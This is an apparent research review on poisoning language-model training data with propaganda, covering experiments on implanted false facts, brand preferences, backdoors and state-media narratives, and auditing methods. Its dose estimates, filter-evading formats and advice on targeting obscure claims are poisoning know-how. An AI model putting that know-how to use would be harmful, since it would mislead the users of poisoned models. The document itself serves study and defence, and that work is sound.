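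In tests with 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, the model typically started to answer in line with the false fact somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. By 10,000 documents, it did so reliably on direct questions about subtle errors and events within its training data. For egregious errors, larger doses continued to strengthen the effect.

The range is 8 to 40 times the 250 documents that implanted the gibberish backdoor, but the two experiments are too different for that ratio to mean much. Slocum and colleagues started with a finished chatbot, which had already seen the contrary evidence in pretraining. Half of their training documents were poison, and they did no clean training afterwards. These conditions made it easier for the poison to work than it would be in a real campaign, where the articles would be mixed with contrary text from the start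 and their effect would then have to survive post-training.

The probability that the original model gave the false answer accounted for roughly 60% of the variation in success between facts on most of the tests. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility, on a scale from 1 to 10, predicted much less. So two narratives with the same number of supporting documents could have very different effects, depending on how well each fits what the model has already learned.

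Even a successful implant did not affect every answer. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated it. The more plausible false facts held up better, and models usually defended them both in arguments with another chatbot and when told that their training had included something false.

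Documents worked much better when they stated the claim clearly and agreed with the rest of the invented story. Realism mattered much less. It made no difference whether the documents attributed the claim to well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all, although replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests. If this also holds in pretraining, imitating a respected newspaper does little to increase a propaganda network's effect on a model, except when it helps the network's pages pass the filters.

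Variety mattered most for questions that the documents did not address directly. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of prompts they used to generate them. Paraphrases of a single text worked nearly as well as varied documents for direct questions, but much worse when the model had to apply the false fact to a related problem, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance budget after learning that cakes bake at 450°F. A campaign that publishes many versions of one article might therefore change a model's answer to the question the article discusses, but not its answers to related questions.

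Slocum and colleagues tested 24 separate factual claims. They did not test moral claims or larger systems of connected beliefs, which make up many propaganda narratives.

### Obscure subjects

The main reason to expect a narrative to need more documents than a trigger is that other text contradicts it, so the argument is weaker when little such text exists. A campaign could invent an incident in a small town, a quotation from a minor official or a laboratory. If no one else has written about the invention, k is close to 0, and the number of documents the campaign needs might stay roughly constant as the corpus grows, as it did for the gibberish backdoor.

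The most relevant false facts in the experiment by Slocum and colleagues concern events after the model's training data ended, so nothing in that data contradicted them. The researchers fine-tuned a smaller model on several false facts at once, then searched its internal activity for a pattern that distinguished false facts from true ones. They could not distinguish any of the false claims about later events from genuine knowledge. However, the original model already found many of these claims plausible. Most of the claims denied that a surprising real event had happened, which is easier to accept than an invented scandal.

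A false narrative needs repetition even when no other text contradicts it. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, recall of invented passages faded although nothing contradicted them, and the small models that Gu and colleagues trained failed to learn biographies that nothing disputed. A handful of pages about an invented laboratory would probably have no usable effect on a model, but several hundred might if the claim behaves like a trigger.

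An obscure claim is also less useful to a propagandist, because few people will ask about it. If it becomes well known, journalists and fact-checkers will write about it, and later corpora will include their articles too. A campaign may do best with a false detail that hardly anyone has written about, on a subject that many people ask about. Whether the detail would appear in answers to general questions depends on how far its effect spreads beyond the wording of the planted text.

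Investigators can estimate how obscure a claim is without access to a company's training data. Kandpal and colleagues compared five training corpora and found that facts with many relevant documents in one usually had many in the others, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97 (1 would mean an identical order). Searching a public corpus should therefore give a rough idea of how much a commercial model's training data contains about a subject. Investigators would still have to read a sample of the documents to estimate how many contradict the claim.

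## How far have planted claims shifted models in experiments?

A few experiments have planted claims instead of triggers. Base models trained from scratch developed a preference for one brand over another at doses close to those used for the gibberish backdoor, and the effect correlated more closely with the amount of poison than with its share of the corpus. Fine-tuning then removed most of the effect from the larger models. The biggest changes in written answers come from experiments that further trained a finished model on little besides the planted text, a concentration no real campaign could expect.

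### A hundred claims in one model

For their belief-manipulation attack, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write questions comparing 50 pairs of competing products and 50 pairs of things with a factual difference. They chose which product to favour at random, but for the factual pairs they always favoured the wrong answer, for example that Europe is larger than Africa, that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest or that a hippopotamus is heavier than an elephant.

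The poison made up 0.1% of the 100-billion-token corpus, or 100 million tokens. Split among all 100 pairs, that is about 1 million tokens each, or 0.001% of the corpus. Zhang and colleagues do not say outright that the pairs shared a training run, but their count of models implies it. They list seven poisoning settings. Six are backdoors (the gibberish backdoor at four rates and two others), which leaves one for belief manipulation.

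An attacker with a single claim to plant may need just a hundredth of the 0.1% usually quoted for this attack, or about 1 million tokens. That is only about 2.4 times the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents that implanted the gibberish backdoor. However, the poison for one pair could have strengthened the effect on others. A model that trains on 50 wrong answers to factual comparisons might learn to get such comparisons wrong in general, and then a single false claim would need more poison than this estimate suggests.

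The poisoned data was also very repetitive. Each pair had 40 training dialogues, typically a one-sentence question and a one-sentence answer. If the dialogues averaged 50 tokens, including chat labels, each would have appeared about 500 times.

After fine-tuning and DPO, the poisoned models preferred the planted answers more often than clean models did on new questions about both products and facts. The strength of the effect had no clear relationship to model size. Zhang and colleagues tried only one dose of poison, so their experiment cannot show how much less would have been enough.

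### Amount and share in base models

Graf and colleagues tested three doses on models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. They trained each poisoned model to favour one brand over a rival: Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions, 40 for training and 20 for testing, with answers that favoured the promoted brand for different reasons, such as safety, cost or comfort. The score is how often a model assigns a higher probability to the favourable answer than to the same answer with the brand names swapped.

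Graf and colleagues express the dose as a share of tokens. Multiplying that share by 40 times the number of parameters gives the approximate number of poisoned tokens. The table below is sorted by that number. The shifts are in percentage points relative to a clean model of the same size, averaged over the three pairs of brands.

| Poisoned tokens | Model size | Poisoning rate | Shift in base model | Shift after fine-tuning |
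|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 60,000 | 150 million | 0.001% | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| 104,000 | 260 million | 0.001% | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 0.01% | 16.0 | 5.3 |
| 1.0 million | 260 million | 0.01% | 15.1 | 2.9 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 |
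| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 | 2.7 |
| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 6.0 million | 150 million | 0.1% | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 10.4 million | 260 million | 0.1% | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 28.4 million | 709 million | 0.1% | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 52.0 million | 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 19.0 | 2.6 |

In the base models, the shift rises almost steadily with the number of poisoned tokens and levels off at around 20 points. The poisoning rate predicts the shift much less well. At a rate of 0.001%, the shift ranged from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest, which had trained on 20 times as many poisoned tokens.

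The best test of whether clean text dilutes the effect of poison comes from two models that trained on similar amounts of poison in corpora of very different sizes. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% poison and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% both trained on roughly 270,000 tokens of it. The smaller model shifted by 9.5 points and the larger by 11.1. The larger model's corpus was 11 times the size, but the extra clean text did not weaken the effect.

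In a second, less tidy match, the 150-million-parameter model shifted by 16.0 points with 600,000 tokens, while the 1.3-billion-parameter model shifted by only 11.2 points with 520,000. Interpolating between the larger model's two lower doses suggests it would have needed about 2.3 million tokens to shift by 16 points. That is nearly four times the smaller model's dose, in a corpus almost nine times as large. So the dose needed for a given shift may grow with the corpus, but more slowly than it would if only the dose's share of the corpus mattered.

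This is fair evidence that a roughly constant amount of poison can shift a brand preference in a base model. It is weaker than Souly and colleagues' evidence for the gibberish backdoor, because Graf and colleagues always increased corpus size and model size together. If larger models learn more from each example, that could offset some of the dilution by clean text and produce the same pattern. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to train models of one size on corpora of different sizes, each containing the same amount of poison.

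Brand preferences are also an easy case. The clean base models chose the promoted brand in 52% to 55% of comparisons, so their training text evidently didn't lean strongly toward either Citroen or Renault. Under the frequency model in the previous section, a claim that little text contradicts doesn't need a larger dose in a larger corpus. So the fact that a constant dose worked for Citroen doesn't mean one would work for a false account of a war.

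The same model would predict nearly complete success at the highest doses. Graf and colleagues' planted texts average about 50 tokens, so a dose of 52 million tokens contains about a million texts, probably far more than all the other comparisons of the two brands in the corpus. But at that dose, the base model chose the promoted brand only 71.5% of the time.

The most likely reason is that those million texts were copies of the same 40, each appearing about 26,000 times. This repetition would teach the model those texts thoroughly but not much about the reasons raised in the test questions. A campaign with more varied material might get past the plateau.

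The lowest doses matter more for judging whether planted comments could work. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attack would take 250 comments, or about 12,500 tokens, but every training run used more poison than that. The smallest dose, equivalent to about 520 comments, shifted the smallest model by 3.0 points. Every run of the 1.3-billion-parameter model used the equivalent of at least 10,400 comments.

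### What fine-tuning removes

Graf and colleagues then fine-tuned every model with the same recipe on clean examples of chat and safe behaviour. At the highest dose, 40% of the shift remained in the smallest model, compared with 4% in the 709-million-parameter model and 14% in the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

The link between dose and effect mostly disappeared too. In the largest model, the remaining shifts were 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points after doses of 520,000, 5.2 million and 52 million tokens of poison. Only the two smallest models still shifted more with every increase in the dose, and the last tenfold increase added just 0.3 points in the 150-million-parameter model. Similar doses also no longer produced similar shifts in models of different sizes. At about 270,000 tokens, the remaining shift was 5.5 points in the 65-million-parameter model and 1.5 points in the 709-million-parameter model.

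Each score is based on 60 test questions, 20 for each pair of brands, so a shift of 2.6 points amounts to one or two questions. All 15 fine-tuned models in the table favour the promoted brand more than their clean counterparts do, which suggests some effect remained. But the three poisoned models of each size are compared with the same clean model, so one unusual clean model could raise all three shifts.

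These results used poison in the form of a chat, with the labels "User" and "Assistant". Developers could easily filter such labels out, so Graf and colleagues also tried the labels "Q" and "A", and no labels at all. At the 0.1% rate, all three formats shifted the base models by 17 to 21 points. After fine-tuning, these shifts remained:

| Model size | "User" and "Assistant" | "Q" and "A" | No labels |
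|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 7.4 | 8.1 | 9.0 |
| 150 million | 5.6 | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| 260 million | 4.9 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| 709 million | 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 2.6 | 2.2 | −0.3 |

Text without labels, which most resembles what a propaganda site publishes, left no effect in the largest model. There are good reasons not to infer from this trend that fine-tuning completely removes planted claims from commercial models.

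Graf and colleagues tested each base model in the same format as its poison, which makes a preference easy to detect, but they tested the fine-tuned models in a chat format that the poison had not used. Some of the apparent loss of the preference after fine-tuning may therefore be a failure to carry it from one format to another. The experiment can't separate this from forgetting, although the result would be the same for someone using the finished chatbot.

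Zhang and colleagues also found that planted preferences survived in models of up to 7 billion parameters, after both fine-tuning and DPO. Their dialogues imitated five chat formats, which may have helped the preference carry over to a sixth. They also used different fine-tuning data. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues described earlier, a backdoor survived post-training better in the larger models. These results suggest that persistence depends heavily on details of the poison and the post-training. Nobody seems to have measured it for a planted claim in a model anywhere near the size of the leading commercial ones.

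### From likelihoods to written answers

Both experiments scored models by comparing the likelihoods of two prepared sentences, such as "HP makes more ink-efficient printers than Epson" and the same sentence with the names reversed. This method takes little compute and can detect small changes, and swapping the names keeps differences in length and wording from affecting the result. But it doesn't measure how often a chatbot would write either sentence, because the chatbot can write many others.

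Suppose a chatbot asked to choose between Epson and HP says 90% of the time that the choice depends on the buyer's needs, recommends Epson 6% of the time and recommends HP 4% of the time. If poisoning lowers Epson to 3% and raises HP to 7%, a comparison of the two brands' likelihoods shows a complete reversal, even though nine users in ten still get the same neutral answer. This could realistically happen with questions about brands or politics, because fine-tuning often teaches models to give balanced answers.

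The measure can also miss a large change. If the planted answer's share of the probability given to the two sentences rose from 5% to 45%, it would still be the less likely of the two, so the test would record no effect. But chatbots usually pick words at random according to their probabilities, so a chatbot might now give the planted answer fairly often. The share of written answers that would change could therefore be larger or smaller than the 19-point shift in Graf and colleagues' score.

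Sample answers from Zhang and colleagues' poisoned models show that poisoning can change what a model writes. After post-training, their 7-billion-parameter model said that Texas was slightly smaller than California, citing invented areas of 121,500 and 126,500 square miles. Texas is actually larger by more than 100,000 square miles. Before post-training, a poisoned model said that Epson printers were capable but recommended HP for its wider range and better handling of paper and ink. The poisoned dialogues contained only short assertions, so the model supplied plausible arguments itself. However, the researchers published these answers as illustrations and calculated their success rates from likelihoods.

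### False medical claims

False medical claims are a harder test of poisoning than brand preferences because the medical literature contradicts them. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, made medical misinformation 0.001% of a model's training data, which came from the Pile. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful completions increased by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

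This rate equals the lowest that Graf and colleagues used and the share for each pair in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Three experiments that poisoned pretraining data therefore found measurable effects from roughly 0.001% of tokens on a subject or group of subjects. In the medical case, the effect appeared despite opposing text. Alber and colleagues counted their target terms in the Pile and found most of the medical concepts in articles and abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research.

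The 4.8% increase is modest, and according to the review it was measured with adversarial prompts, which the researchers designed to bring out harmful answers. An ordinary patient's question might produce a smaller increase. In this experiment, a developer who looked only at benchmark scores would have missed the damage.

Alber and colleagues also built a defence that checks a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. An equivalent for politics would be much harder to build, because many political narratives concern motives and blame, which a database of agreed facts doesn't cover.

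### Extra training on a finished model

Pretraining a model from scratch is expensive, so other researchers use continued pretraining, in which they train an existing model further on poisoned text, still by predicting the next token. Developers also update models with newer text this way, so the method is somewhat realistic. But it differs from poisoning the original training data in ways that mostly favour the attacker.

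In ordinary pretraining, a campaign's articles are scattered among billions of other documents. In these experiments, as in the one by Slocum and colleagues, the poisoned text makes up much of the new data, and often no clean training follows to weaken its effect. But the model in these experiments already has knowledge that the poison has to overcome. A campaign about a new event might shape what a model first learns about it, which would be easier.

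The February 2026 version of *Layer of Truth* applies this method to general knowledge. The researchers paired questions with a correct answer and a plausible false one, such as Paris and Marseille for the capital of France. They wrote texts stating one answer or the other in the style of encyclopaedias, news reports, forums, social media and academic papers. Then they continued training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters only on texts about 52 of these questions.

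They varied the proportion of false texts among those about the questions being tested, which corresponds to s / (s + k) in the frequency model. The poisoning rate in the earlier experiments was instead a share of a whole corpus.

| False share of the texts | Written answers that gave the planted answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% and 100% | More than 55%, with a peak of about 64% |

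According to the paper's abstract, poisoning 50% to 100% of the texts flipped over 55% of responses, but the detailed results support this only for 90% and 100%. Between a quarter and a third of answers were ambiguous, usually matching neither option. Among the clear answers, the planted one made up roughly 10% when 10% of the texts were false and a little over 40% when half were, which is close to the frequency model's prediction. What the models had learned about Paris in their original training seems to have influenced their answers much less than the new texts did, probably because the new texts came last and were about nothing else.

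The result at 10% is the most relevant to a campaign, because writing a tenth of everything on a subject would take a network a great deal of work. At that share, the model in this experiment gave the planted claim in less than a tenth of its answers.

When all the texts were false, a visible shift appeared after about 1,000 training steps. The paper puts this at around 100,000 tokens, but the batch size and text length in its appendix allow up to 1,024 tokens a step, or about 1 million in total and 20,000 for each of the 52 questions. The models' answers stayed stable for long stretches and then switched rapidly, so a measurement taken just before the switch would have suggested that the poison was having no effect.

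False answers were easiest to plant for common, concrete facts and harder to plant for specialised facts and those tied to a particular date. This is surprising, because Slocum and colleagues had found that claims a model considered implausible were harder to implant. There were only 52 items, so the pattern may be due to which questions and alternatives the researchers chose.

*Layer of Truth* also traces where in the model the change occurs. The researchers replaced a poisoned model's internal state at one layer with the clean model's state, which restored the correct preference in up to 56.8% of cases, mostly near the last layers. Pham and colleagues had also found that conflicts between facts affect a model's last layers most. Much of the original knowledge may therefore still be present after poisoning, and later clean training could recover it.

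The poisoned models did far worse on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, even when only 10% of the texts were false, so the abstract's claim that the attack leaves overall performance intact is hard to accept. Similar training without false texts caused a much smaller decline. Early in training, the models gave coherent false explanations when asked, but after more than 1,000 steps their explanations broke down into loops and fragments. A developer would notice damage like this. It also means the models may have changed their answers partly because narrow training had disrupted them more generally.

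### Chinese state media

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, used real propaganda, including Chinese newspaper articles they had traced to government scripts. They continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model with little Chinese in its training data, on up to 64,000 of these articles. For comparison, they trained other copies on unscripted articles from state-controlled media with matching topics and dates, and on a random sample of other Chinese web pages. They then put each copy through standard post-training in English.

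Researchers asked the models 144 questions about China in Chinese and compared each written answer with the answer from the model without extra Chinese training. If the extra training made no difference, the new answer would be more favourable to the Chinese government about half the time. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, it was more favourable almost 80% of the time.

Training on any of the three kinds of Chinese text made the answers more favourable, so some of the change came simply from training on Chinese. Scripted articles had the strongest effect, even compared with other state-controlled coverage of similar events. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on ordinary web pages answered yes. The model trained on 64,000 unscripted state-media articles answered no and described a hybrid system. The one trained on scripted articles called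 China a democracy.

This experiment comes closest to planting a narrative, because the texts came from an actual state, the questions were open-ended, and the effect persisted after post-training. But the 80% figure counts how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much, so a slightly warmer phrase counts the same as a complete reversal. The post-training was also in English, which may have done little to change what the model had learned in Chinese. And because the model started with so little Chinese, a few thousand articles could make up a large part of its Chinese-language training text about Chinese politics.

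The effect was strongest for questions in Chinese. It spread to Japanese and, less strongly, to Korean, which both share some written characters with Chinese. It also reached English. *Layer of Truth* found a similar pattern with its false facts. When the researchers translated the questions into Russian, the models gave fewer correct answers than before the poisoning, but more of their errors were ambiguous answers rather than the planted one. A campaign may therefore have to publish in every language where it wants to change answers.

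Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, but emphasise that they can't know how well this approximates the training of commercial models. They used other methods to look for signs of the same influence in those models.

The researchers began with CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus built from Common Crawl. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with the scripted articles or with articles from an official propaganda app. That is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the state's wording reached the corpus through other sites.

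The researchers checked whether commercial models had trained on such text by giving them the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic correctly completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web. Messing, a co-author, later found substantially higher rates in newer models.

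Finally, they asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants, who did not know which answer was which, judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answers more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was about 50%. When a language model judged the answers instead, larger models showed a bigger gap than smaller ones from the same company. It rated the Chinese answers more favourable 84.0% of the time for GPT-4o and 72.6% for GPT-3.5. The gap also appeared with questions that real users had asked. Across 37 other countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, answering in the local language tended to make models more favourable to the government where press freedom was lower.

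Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of these results could have another explanation, but argue that the influence of state media on training data fits all of them best. There is a strong case that a government that dominates the text in its own language affects what models say in that language. It is less clear how much of the gap comes from the state's own articles, because censorship also removes criticism from the Chinese web, and people who write in Chinese may hold different views from people who write in English. In the training experiment, ordinary Chinese web pages also made the answers more favourable, even though the researchers excluded state-media documents from that sample.

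## How much should the experiments change the odds that a campaign worked?

A campaign's chance of changing a chatbot's answers is the product of its chances at each stage from the web page to the finished model. Laboratory experiments help to estimate some of these chances, and Bayes' rule combines those estimates with evidence from audits of real chatbots.

### The conditions as a product

The six conditions from the start reduce to three factors. Let D mean that a model's training data included enough of the campaign's text, B that the text shifted the base model, and V that the effect was visible in the finished chatbot's answers. Then

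P(worked) = P(D) × P(B | D) × P(V | D, B).

| Factor | Illustrative value | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Enough text included | 0.5 | Audits of archives and open corpora, tests of crawling and filtering |
| Base model shifted, given enough text | 0.6 | Pretraining experiments that plant claims and, less directly, those that plant triggers |
| Effect visible after post-training, given a shifted base model | 0.2 | Experiments that post-train a poisoned model and read its answers |

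With these values, the campaign has a 6% chance of having worked. The values are illustrative, and nobody seems to have measured them for a real campaign.

"Enough" has to mean the same dose in the first two factors. A dose of 250 documents is more likely than a larger one to be in the training data, but less likely to shift the base model. Someone who estimates the first factor for 250 documents and the second from an experiment with millions of poisoned tokens will overestimate the product.

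The 6% also applies to one narrative in one model. If a campaign pushed 20 narratives and each had an independent 6% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 71%. In practice, the narratives would go through the same filters and post-training, so they would tend to succeed or fail together, and the figure would be somewhere between 6% and 71%. Someone who claims that a campaign "worked" should therefore specify what it changed.

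The 250-document result of Souly and colleagues mainly affects the second factor. Suppose a sceptic had put that factor at 0.1, because he expected trillions of clean tokens to dilute the poison, and raised it to 0.6 after reading the result. The other two factors multiply to 0.1, so his estimate for the whole chain would rise from 1% to 6%. Even if he became certain that the base model would shift, his estimate would rise only to 10%.

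### From the laboratory to a deployed model

Statisticians call the question of whether a result holds outside the study external validity. A drug trial might enrol mostly young patients, for example, when most of the people who will take the drug are old. Work on transportability asks when researchers can calculate the effect in the second group from the results in the first. In the simplest case, they measure the effect at each age and reweight:

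effect in the target group = Σ (effect at age z in the trial) × (share of the target group aged z).

Reweighting a trial's results by age works only if age is the difference that matters and the trial included people of every relevant age. If nobody over 80 took part, reweighting cannot supply a result for that group. Poisoning experiments have the same problem, because none covers a model of the largest commercial size with commercial post-training. Any estimate for such a model is an extrapolation, though the experiments sometimes indicate whether a difference would raise or lower the estimate.

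| Difference from the laboratory | Effect on the campaign's chances | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Unclear | Larger base models seem to learn more from each example, but experiments disagree about what remains after post-training |
| More training data per parameter | Probably lower for narratives | Extra data did not weaken the gibberish backdoor, but experiments with invented biographies suggest that facts need more repetition |
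| Heavier post-training | Lower, if it covers the subject | Clean examples can overwrite a planted response, but may leave a planted fact uncorrected |
| Filters | Lower | Most experimenters add the poison after filtering |
| No control over format | Unclear, probably lower for preferences | Experimenters often write poison that resembles a chat, while campaigns mostly publish articles |

Zhang and colleagues cite three studies that suggest larger models are more susceptible to poisoning and one that found no clear relationship. They suggest that incomplete training may have hidden any effect of size in their own models. They trained their 7-billion-parameter model on only about 14 tokens per parameter, compared with 166 for their smallest.

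The evidence on format is mixed too. In the largest model that Graf and colleagues trained, unlabelled text left no brand preference after fine-tuning. But in Hu and colleagues' experiment, a backdoor planted through ordinary prose survived post-training much better than one planted through imitation conversations. A campaign's articles might resemble either case, depending on whether the model learns the narrative as a preference or as a fact.

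Filters affect how much text reaches the model, so they belong in the first factor. Lowering the second factor for them too would count their effect twice. Filters can also remove text that contradicts the campaign, which would make its remaining articles more effective.

The experiment with Chinese state media is a better guide to what a government can do in its own language than to what a foreign network can do in English. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is rare in training data and spoken mostly in one country. A propaganda network writing in English could meet the first two conditions but not the third.

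### Adding evidence from a chatbot

The 6% is a prior. Bayes' rule shows how to update it, and the arithmetic is easiest with odds. A probability of 6% corresponds to odds of 0.06 / 0.94, or about 0.064. The rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | worked) / P(evidence | did not work).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose an investigator finds a chatbot repeating the campaign's narrative. The probability of this finding might be 0.9 if the campaign changed the model's weights. It could still be 0.7 if the campaign did not change them, because the chatbot could have found the narrative through web search or learned it from ordinary news coverage. The likelihood ratio is then only 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, which raises the odds to 0.082 and the probability from 6% to about 7.6%.

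A value as high as 0.7 is plausible even though chatbots usually do not repeat propaganda. An investigator who asks often enough will probably find an example, even if repetition is rare and has nothing to do with training. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 prompts based on Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They used four copies of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which gave 32 answers to each prompt and 416 in total. Only 5% of the answers supported the false claim. But if every answer had an independent 5% chance of supporting the claim, the chance of at least one such answer among 32 would be 81%.

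Alyukov and colleagues also tried to distinguish a training effect from what they call data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. They reasoned that successful grooming should produce references to Pravda sites across all kinds of prompts. But the 34 answers that referred to those sites came almost entirely from prompts about narrow or obscure claims. The researchers took this as support for the data void explanation.

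These results make search a plausible explanation, but the concentration on obscure claims is weak evidence against a training effect. A model should also learn a planted claim most easily when little text contradicts it. Both explanations therefore predict more repetition on obscure subjects, so the likelihood ratio for that pattern is close to 1. A link to a Pravda page is weak evidence for a training effect, since search alone can produce it.

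Evidence would be more useful if it were much less likely without a training effect. For example, a chatbot with search turned off might repeat a false detail found only in the campaign's texts, while an older model does not. If that result were five times as likely with a training effect as without one (0.5 against 0.1, for example), the probability of a training effect would rise from 6% to about 24%. Reaching 50% would take a ratio of about 16.

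The controls used by Waight and colleagues make their findings more informative because each rules out a way of getting the result without an effect of state media. Their models answered questions about China more favourably in Chinese than in English. The same models showed no clear tendency to favour the British or American government in Chinese, as they would have if their answers in Chinese were more favourable to every government. In the study of 37 countries, the relationship with press freedom remained when the researchers replaced English with Chinese or Spanish as the comparison language, so it was not a peculiarity of English.

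Search can also make a model's answers differ between languages. Li and colleagues found that these differences grew especially when models retrieved articles from state media aimed at foreign audiences. An auditor who leaves search on therefore can't attribute such differences to training.

Several weak findings can add up to a strong case. If three findings each have a likelihood ratio of 2 and are independent under both hypotheses, their combined ratio is 8, which raises the probability that a campaign worked from 6% to 34%. If all three could result from the same search engine finding the same page, multiplying the ratios exaggerates the evidence. Waight and colleagues combine their six studies in this way, and their argument is strongest where the studies have different weaknesses. This is true of their memorization test, which examines what commercial models trained on, and their training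 experiment, which examines how such text affects a model. Their two comparisons of Chinese and English answers, one using the researchers' own questions and the other using real users' questions, share most of their alternative explanations.

### Which input matters most?

The table below changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their values in the worked example. The last column gives the probability that the campaign worked, given that an investigator has found a chatbot repeating the narrative. The ranges are also illustrative, and are wider where the experiments leave more doubt.

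| Input | Starting value | Values tried | Probability that the campaign worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough text included | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 3.1% to 12.0% |
| Base model shifted | 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 3.8% to 11.3% |
| Effect visible after post-training | 0.2 | 0.02 to 0.6 | 0.8% to 22.0% |
| Chatbot repeats the narrative if the campaign worked | 0.9 | 0.7 to 1 | 6.0% to 8.4% |
| Chatbot repeats the narrative if it did not | 0.7 | 0.9 to 0.09 | 6.0% to 39.0% |

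The first three inputs multiply, so doubling any of them doubles the prior. The post-training factor matters most because it is the least certain, so an experiment that follows a planted narrative through realistic post-training would narrow the estimate much more than another one that stops at the base model.

The last input has the widest range, and investigators have the most control over it because they can choose a test that a model would rarely fail without the campaign's text. It hardly matters whether a successful campaign would make a chatbot repeat the narrative with a probability of 0.7 or 1.

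### A threshold for one behaviour is not a threshold for another

Different behaviours can need different doses of poison. Zhang and colleagues' jailbreak failed at a dose that was more than enough for their gibberish backdoor, so the 250-document result doesn't show that 250 propaganda articles are enough to plant a narrative.

Another behaviour can also require fewer poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues describe earlier work in which 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to make a model treat arbitrary words and phrases as negative. That attack used a different model and a later stage of training, so 100 is no better than 250 as a general threshold. The 250-document result therefore doesn't set a minimum or maximum for the number of documents needed to teach a model a narrative.

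### Archived pages are not a dose

DFRLab counted roughly 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl and wrote that such a concentration of propaganda "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses". But a model trains only on the pages that remain after filtering, and whether it picks up a particular narrative depends on the remaining pages that support it.

Suppose that 14% of the pages pass the filters, the rough guess made earlier for a network's own sites. That leaves 5,600 pages, or 2,800 if half are near-copies that the developer removes. The archive count doesn't show how many narratives these pages cover. If they are spread evenly over 100 narratives, each narrative gets 28 documents, about a ninth of the 250 that implanted the gibberish backdoor. If they are spread evenly over five, each gets 560, more than twice the 250.

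The dose also differs between models, because a page archived after a model's training data ends contributes nothing to that model. Some archived pages contain no article text. DFRLab found this with Glassbridge, a Chinese network whose sites load their articles with scripts that Common Crawl does not run.

Counting only a campaign's own pages can also underestimate the dose. A count limited to known government and news sites would have missed nearly 90% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state media. An obscure network probably has fewer imitators than the Chinese government, but an investigator can check by searching for the network's phrases as well as its domains.

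### Finding no effect does not prove there was none

An auditor who asks too few questions can miss a real effect. At the highest dose, Graf and colleagues' largest model still showed a shift of 2.6 percentage points after fine-tuning. An auditor could test for a shift of that size in written answers by prompting a suspect model and a comparison model to choose between two claims, then comparing how often each chooses the campaign's claim.

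Let p₁ and p₂ be the true rates for the two models. The number of independent prompts that each model has to answer is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of the stated size (80% power). For a shift from 50% to 52.6%, the formula gives roughly 5,800 prompts per model. Because the formula divides by the square of the shift, detecting a shift half as large requires about four times as many prompts.

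| Shift from 50% | Prompts per model |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 39,200 |
| 2.6 points | 5,800 |
| 5 points | 1,560 |
| 10 points | 385 |
| 19 points | 100 |

The number of prompts needed also depends on the starting rate. If the comparison model repeated the claim in only 5% of answers, detecting a rise to 7.6% would take about 1,370 prompts per model. Giving both models the same prompts can also reduce the number needed. If two otherwise similar models disagreed on only a tenth of the prompts, about 1,160 would be enough to detect the 2.6-point shift.

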